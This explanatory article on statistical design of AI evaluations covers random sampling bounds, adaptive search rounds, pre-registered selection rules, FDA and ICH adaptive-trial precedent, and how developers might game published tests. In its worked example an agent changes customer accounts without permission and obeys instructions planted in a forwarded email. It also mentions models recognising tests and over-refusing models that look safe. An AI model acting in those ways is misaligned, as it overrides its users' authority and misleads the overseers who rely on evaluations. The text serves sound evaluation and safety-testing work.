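| Averages for many kinds of use | Their inputs overlap | One shared random battery, reweighted for each use |
| Difficulty at which failures begin | Results mostly follow the scale | Two or three rounds of narrowing, more if time allows |
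| Worst of many categories | Most are far from the worst | Two to four rounds that drop the clear losers |
| Worst category | Few categories, or nearly equal failure rates | One round with equal runs per category |
| Ranking of a few models | Some scores are close | The same random items for all, then more shared items for the close pairs |
| Ability of many very different models | Earlier models' answers to every item are on record | Adaptive test based on item response theory |
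| Unknown failures | Responses give clues | Random sample, a few adaptive rounds, then fresh runs to measure the findings |
| Unknown failures | Responses give no clues | The largest random sample the budget allows |
| Any of these | The developer may have trained on the items | The same design with secret items, drawn after the model is finished |
| Any of these | The model may recognise tests | The same design, with items from records of real use where possible |

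### A safety evaluation with 3,000 runs

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that manages customers' accounts. An evaluator wants to know how often the agent changes an account without permission, and what leads it to do so. The company has a log of two million requests to an earlier version, sorted into 20 categories. A second language model grades each run from 0 (no sign of a violation) to 10 (a clear violation), and the evaluator counts a score of 7 or more as a failure.

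#### 1,500 runs for the overall rate

The evaluator draws 1,500 requests at random from the log, taking from each category in proportion to its share. If none of them fails, the overall failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Fixing the shares doesn't weaken this bound, because at any given overall failure rate, it never makes a sample with no failures more likely than plain random sampling does. The two methods are equally likely to produce such a sample when all categories fail equally often.

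The bound applies only to the overall failure rate on requests like those in the log. A category with 1% of the requests gets 15 runs, so its own failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

The bound also depends on the grader. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, gives the expected share of runs that an imperfect grader flags as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of failures that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it will report about 15 failures in a sample that has none, so a person should check every flagged run.

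#### 1,000 runs for the search

A sample without failures can still show where the agent is weakest, because some categories will have higher average grades than others. The evaluator uses these grades to plan four rounds of 250 runs.

1. Send 20 new requests in each of the ten categories with the highest average grades, and five in each of the others.
2. Send 40 in each of the five categories that now have the highest grades, and divide the other 50 among the remaining 15.
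3. Take the requests with the highest grades so far, write 200 variations on them, and spend 50 runs on other categories.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new results.

The rounds move from broad to deep. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the trade-off between breadth and depth with two ways to spend 50 hours of human testing. Fifty testers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks cover more kinds of failure, while five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind of attack produce harder tests. The 50 runs outside the weakest categories guard against too narrow a search. In *AuditBench*, auditors who had read summaries of earlier conversations often looked only for more of what the summaries described.

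#### 500 runs to measure what the search found

Suppose the search shows that the agent sometimes obeys instructions in a forwarded email that claims to come from the company's own staff. The failure rate within the search could greatly overstate how often this happens, and selecting the worst results adds further bias. If an evaluator tested 20 categories 20 times each, and every category had a true failure rate of 10%, the worst-looking category would show a rate of about 24% on average.

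The evaluator therefore writes down exactly which requests count as this type, finds all 2,000 of them in the log, and runs the agent again on 500 chosen at random. If 60 of these fail, the failure rate for such requests is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. These requests make up 0.1% of the log, so they add about 0.012 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or about 120 failures a day for an agent that handles a million requests a day.

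The random sample of 1,500 had an 84% chance of missing this failure. If the evaluator had spent all 3,000 runs on the random sample, the chance would still have been 70%. The random sample is still needed, because the agent could have other failures that the search missed, and the only limit on their rate is the sample's bound of about 0.2%.

With five findings to measure, each gets 100 runs, and the margin of error can reach 10 percentage points instead of 4. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator can draw 500 more random requests from the log. If all 2,000 are clean, the bound falls to 0.15%. The chance of a wrong bound stays at or below 5% even with this extension, because the evaluator reports the lower figure only if all 2,000 runs are clean.

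There is no proof that 1,500, 1,000 and 500 are the best numbers. Moving 750 runs from the random sample to the search would double the bound to 0.4%. That could be worthwhile if responses contain many clues, or if the company will monitor the agent closely after release. If the first two rounds of the search produce no useful clues, the remaining 500 search runs would be more useful in the random sample.

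### The same budget for a capability ranking

Now suppose the evaluator has 3,000 runs to rank ten models on coding problems. Most of the budget goes to running every model on the same items, because the evaluator isn't searching for a hidden failure.

The evaluator first gives all ten models the same 200 random problems, which takes 2,000 runs. If exactly one model in a pair is right on 20% of the problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Suppose this is precise enough to distinguish each of six models from every other model, while the remaining four form two close pairs. The evaluator then uses the last 1,000 runs to test each of these four on another 250 shared problems, which reduces the standard error of the difference within each pair to 2.1 points.

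If the evaluator had divided the budget equally, each model would have had 300 problems, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.1 points for every pair would have taken 4,500 runs, so the second round saves a third of them. The saving disappears if all ten models have similar scores. The evaluator also has to correct for looking at the results twice.

A comparison on shared items can still be unfair if the grader's error rate differs between models. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of this problem with attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that succeed. A grader might wrongly flag 1% of one model's harmless responses and 3% of another's, perhaps because the second model's confused responses tend to ramble. Two equally safe models would then seem to differ by about two percentage points.

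If the 3,000 runs must instead cover 60 checkpoints from a training run, each checkpoint gets only 50. An adaptive test for each checkpoint is then better, provided the benchmark has a good record of earlier models' answers.

### Committing to an adaptive procedure in advance

An evaluator can commit to an adaptive procedure before testing starts, even though nobody knows yet which tests it will select. The commitment is a document with three main parts:

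- The selection rule states how the transcript determines the next round. For the first search round above, it would name the ten categories with the highest average grades and say how to break ties.
- The stopping rule gives the maximum number of runs and rounds, and any result that ends the evaluation sooner.
- The analysis plan defines a failure, names the version of the grader, and says which runs count towards which estimate.

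The document should also specify the exact version of the model under test and how the evaluator will generate random numbers. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a written specification for adversarial tests that lists the attack categories, a minimum number of items for each, the intended range of difficulty and the scoring criteria. In its chapter, the lab also advises including harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything sensitive would look safe.

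The evaluator logs every request, response and grade. Someone else can later apply the selection rule to the log and check that it selects the same next round at every step. To prove that the plan came first, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing starts. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the document.

People and language models that invent tests don't follow a rule this exact. For a language model, the evaluator can fix the version, instructions and sampling settings, although a rerun may still produce different prompts. Human testers can work freely within the 1,000 search runs, as long as the plan fixes their budget and when they must describe what they found. Their choices can't bias the reported rates, which come only from the random sample and the fresh runs.

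### What drug regulators require

Drug regulators already have rules for experiments that change as results come in. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for companies, defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial's own subjects. A company might drop a treatment that isn't working, choose between doses, or stop early. For example, the heart-failure trial PARADIGM-HF had three planned interim analyses, after a third, a half and two thirds of the expected deaths and hospital admissions. The trial stopped after the third analysis because the drug's advantage had crossed a limit set in advance.

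Under the guidance's four principles, a trial should limit the chance of a wrong conclusion, produce reliable estimates, have a design that is completely specified in advance, and keep knowledge of interim results from affecting how it is run. Before the trial starts, the company gives the FDA the number and timing of the interim analyses, the rule for each adaptation, the statistical methods, and a plan for who may see the data. If it relied on simulations to check the design, it also submits the code and random seeds. After the trial, it submits the interim results, minutes of the committees' discussions, and evidence that it followed the plan.

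Simulation is especially useful when an adaptive procedure is too complicated to analyse by hand. The evaluator runs the complete procedure on invented models with known failure rates and counts how often it gives a wrong answer. With 10,000 simulated evaluations, the evaluator can estimate an error rate near 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The FDA's treatment of changes to the plan is also useful:

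- A committee may depart from the adaptation rule if the plan says what could justify this and uses statistics that remain valid when it happens.
- The company may change the number or timing of interim analyses for reasons unrelated to the treatment's effect, such as slow enrolment. Bringing the next analysis forward because the last result was almost good enough is not acceptable.
- A rule for abandoning an unpromising trial can be a mere guideline, because giving up early can't produce a false claim that the drug works.

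The last point also applies to safety evaluations. An evaluator trying to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit can stop testing whenever the model looks unsafe, without raising the chance of certifying an unsafe model.

#### The draft international guideline

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (June 2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It focuses on trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and it asks companies to keep adaptations few and simple at that stage and to justify each one. It warns that changing a trial's size in response to the treatment's apparent effect can more than double the chance of a false positive if the analysis ignores the change. It also recommends comparing results from before and after each adaptation, since a large difference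 may mean that the trial itself changed.

The FDA published the draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) in September 2025 with the label "Not for implementation". Existing regional guidance stays in force until ICH agrees on a final text, so the 2019 document still applies in the United States. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and industry groups objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones. The European Medicines Agency is passing such comments on to the drafting group, according to its *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*. ICH's assembly adopted a different final guideline, on good clinical practice, in June 2026. It next meets on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for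 Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

The industry's complaint has some merit for AI evaluations too, because a fixed battery of outdated public questions needs justifying at least as much as an adaptive search. But for a final pass-or-fail decision, ICH's preference for few and simple adaptations seems right, since outsiders have to check each one.

#### Where the precedent doesn't carry over

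A developer can repeat an AI evaluation in an afternoon, whereas repeating a large drug trial takes years. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An evaluation plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them, including those on slightly changed versions of the model.

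A trial also has a short list of options, such as two doses or four treatments, so a company can write down every possible path. That isn't possible in a search for unknown failures, so the 3,000-run plan separates searching from measuring. Drug development has a similar distinction. The FDA doesn't generally hold exploratory trials to the same statistical standards as trials that must prove a drug works, and ICH says an adaptive confirmatory trial shouldn't replace proper exploration of doses beforehand.

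Much of the regulators' advice on confidentiality concerns what people might do if they learn how a trial is going. For example, doctors who learn that a treatment seems to be failing may try less hard to keep patients in the trial. A model that starts every run from a fresh context can't learn how earlier runs went, so for AI the precautions have to focus on the developer. The trial rules also don't cover the possibility that a model behaves differently because it is being tested, since drugs don't do this.

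Regulators can also reject an application that departs from its plan. An AI evaluator without that authority has to rely on published plans and logs, which help only if other people read them.

### Whether developers can game a published rule

A developer who knows the selection rule in advance could try to steer the search. Suppose the rule drops a category after 20 runs without a failure. If the 20 requests are public, the developer can train the model to pass just those. The search then drops the category, even though the model may fail as often as before on other requests in it.

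The evaluator can prevent this by publishing the rule and drawing the requests at random from a large secret pool. A category with a true failure rate of 10% then has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure, compared with 82% for a category with a failure rate of 1%. To get the category dropped reliably, the developer has to make failures rare across the whole pool, which is mostly what the evaluator wants. The developer could still train the model on the pool's style of request and neglect others, so the pool should be as varied as actual use.

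The objection applies at least as strongly to a public fixed battery, where the developer knows every item as well as the rule. But adaptive testing has its own weakness, because the choice of later tests reveals how the model did on earlier ones. The FDA describes the same problem in clinical trials, where someone who knows the rule and the trial's new size can sometimes calculate the interim result. A developer who runs the model on its own servers and sees 40 new requests about refunds in the second round can infer that refunds are a weak point. It could then fix just that before the third round.

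The evaluator can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy of the model and mixing the chosen requests with others. Both regulators suggest making adaptation rules coarse, so that many results lead to the same change. They also allow a company to keep the exact rule in a restricted document and describe only the general approach in the main protocol. Similarly, an evaluator could publish a hash of the full rule before testing and the rule itself afterwards.

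Outsiders can fully check the results only if they can also see the requests, but once a request is public, the evaluator can't reuse it as a secret test item. An agent like the one in the example receives new requests every day, so the evaluator can replace published ones from the log, as far as customers' privacy allows. Difficult exam questions are much harder to replace because experts have to write each one, so an evaluator may prefer to show them only to an independent auditor.
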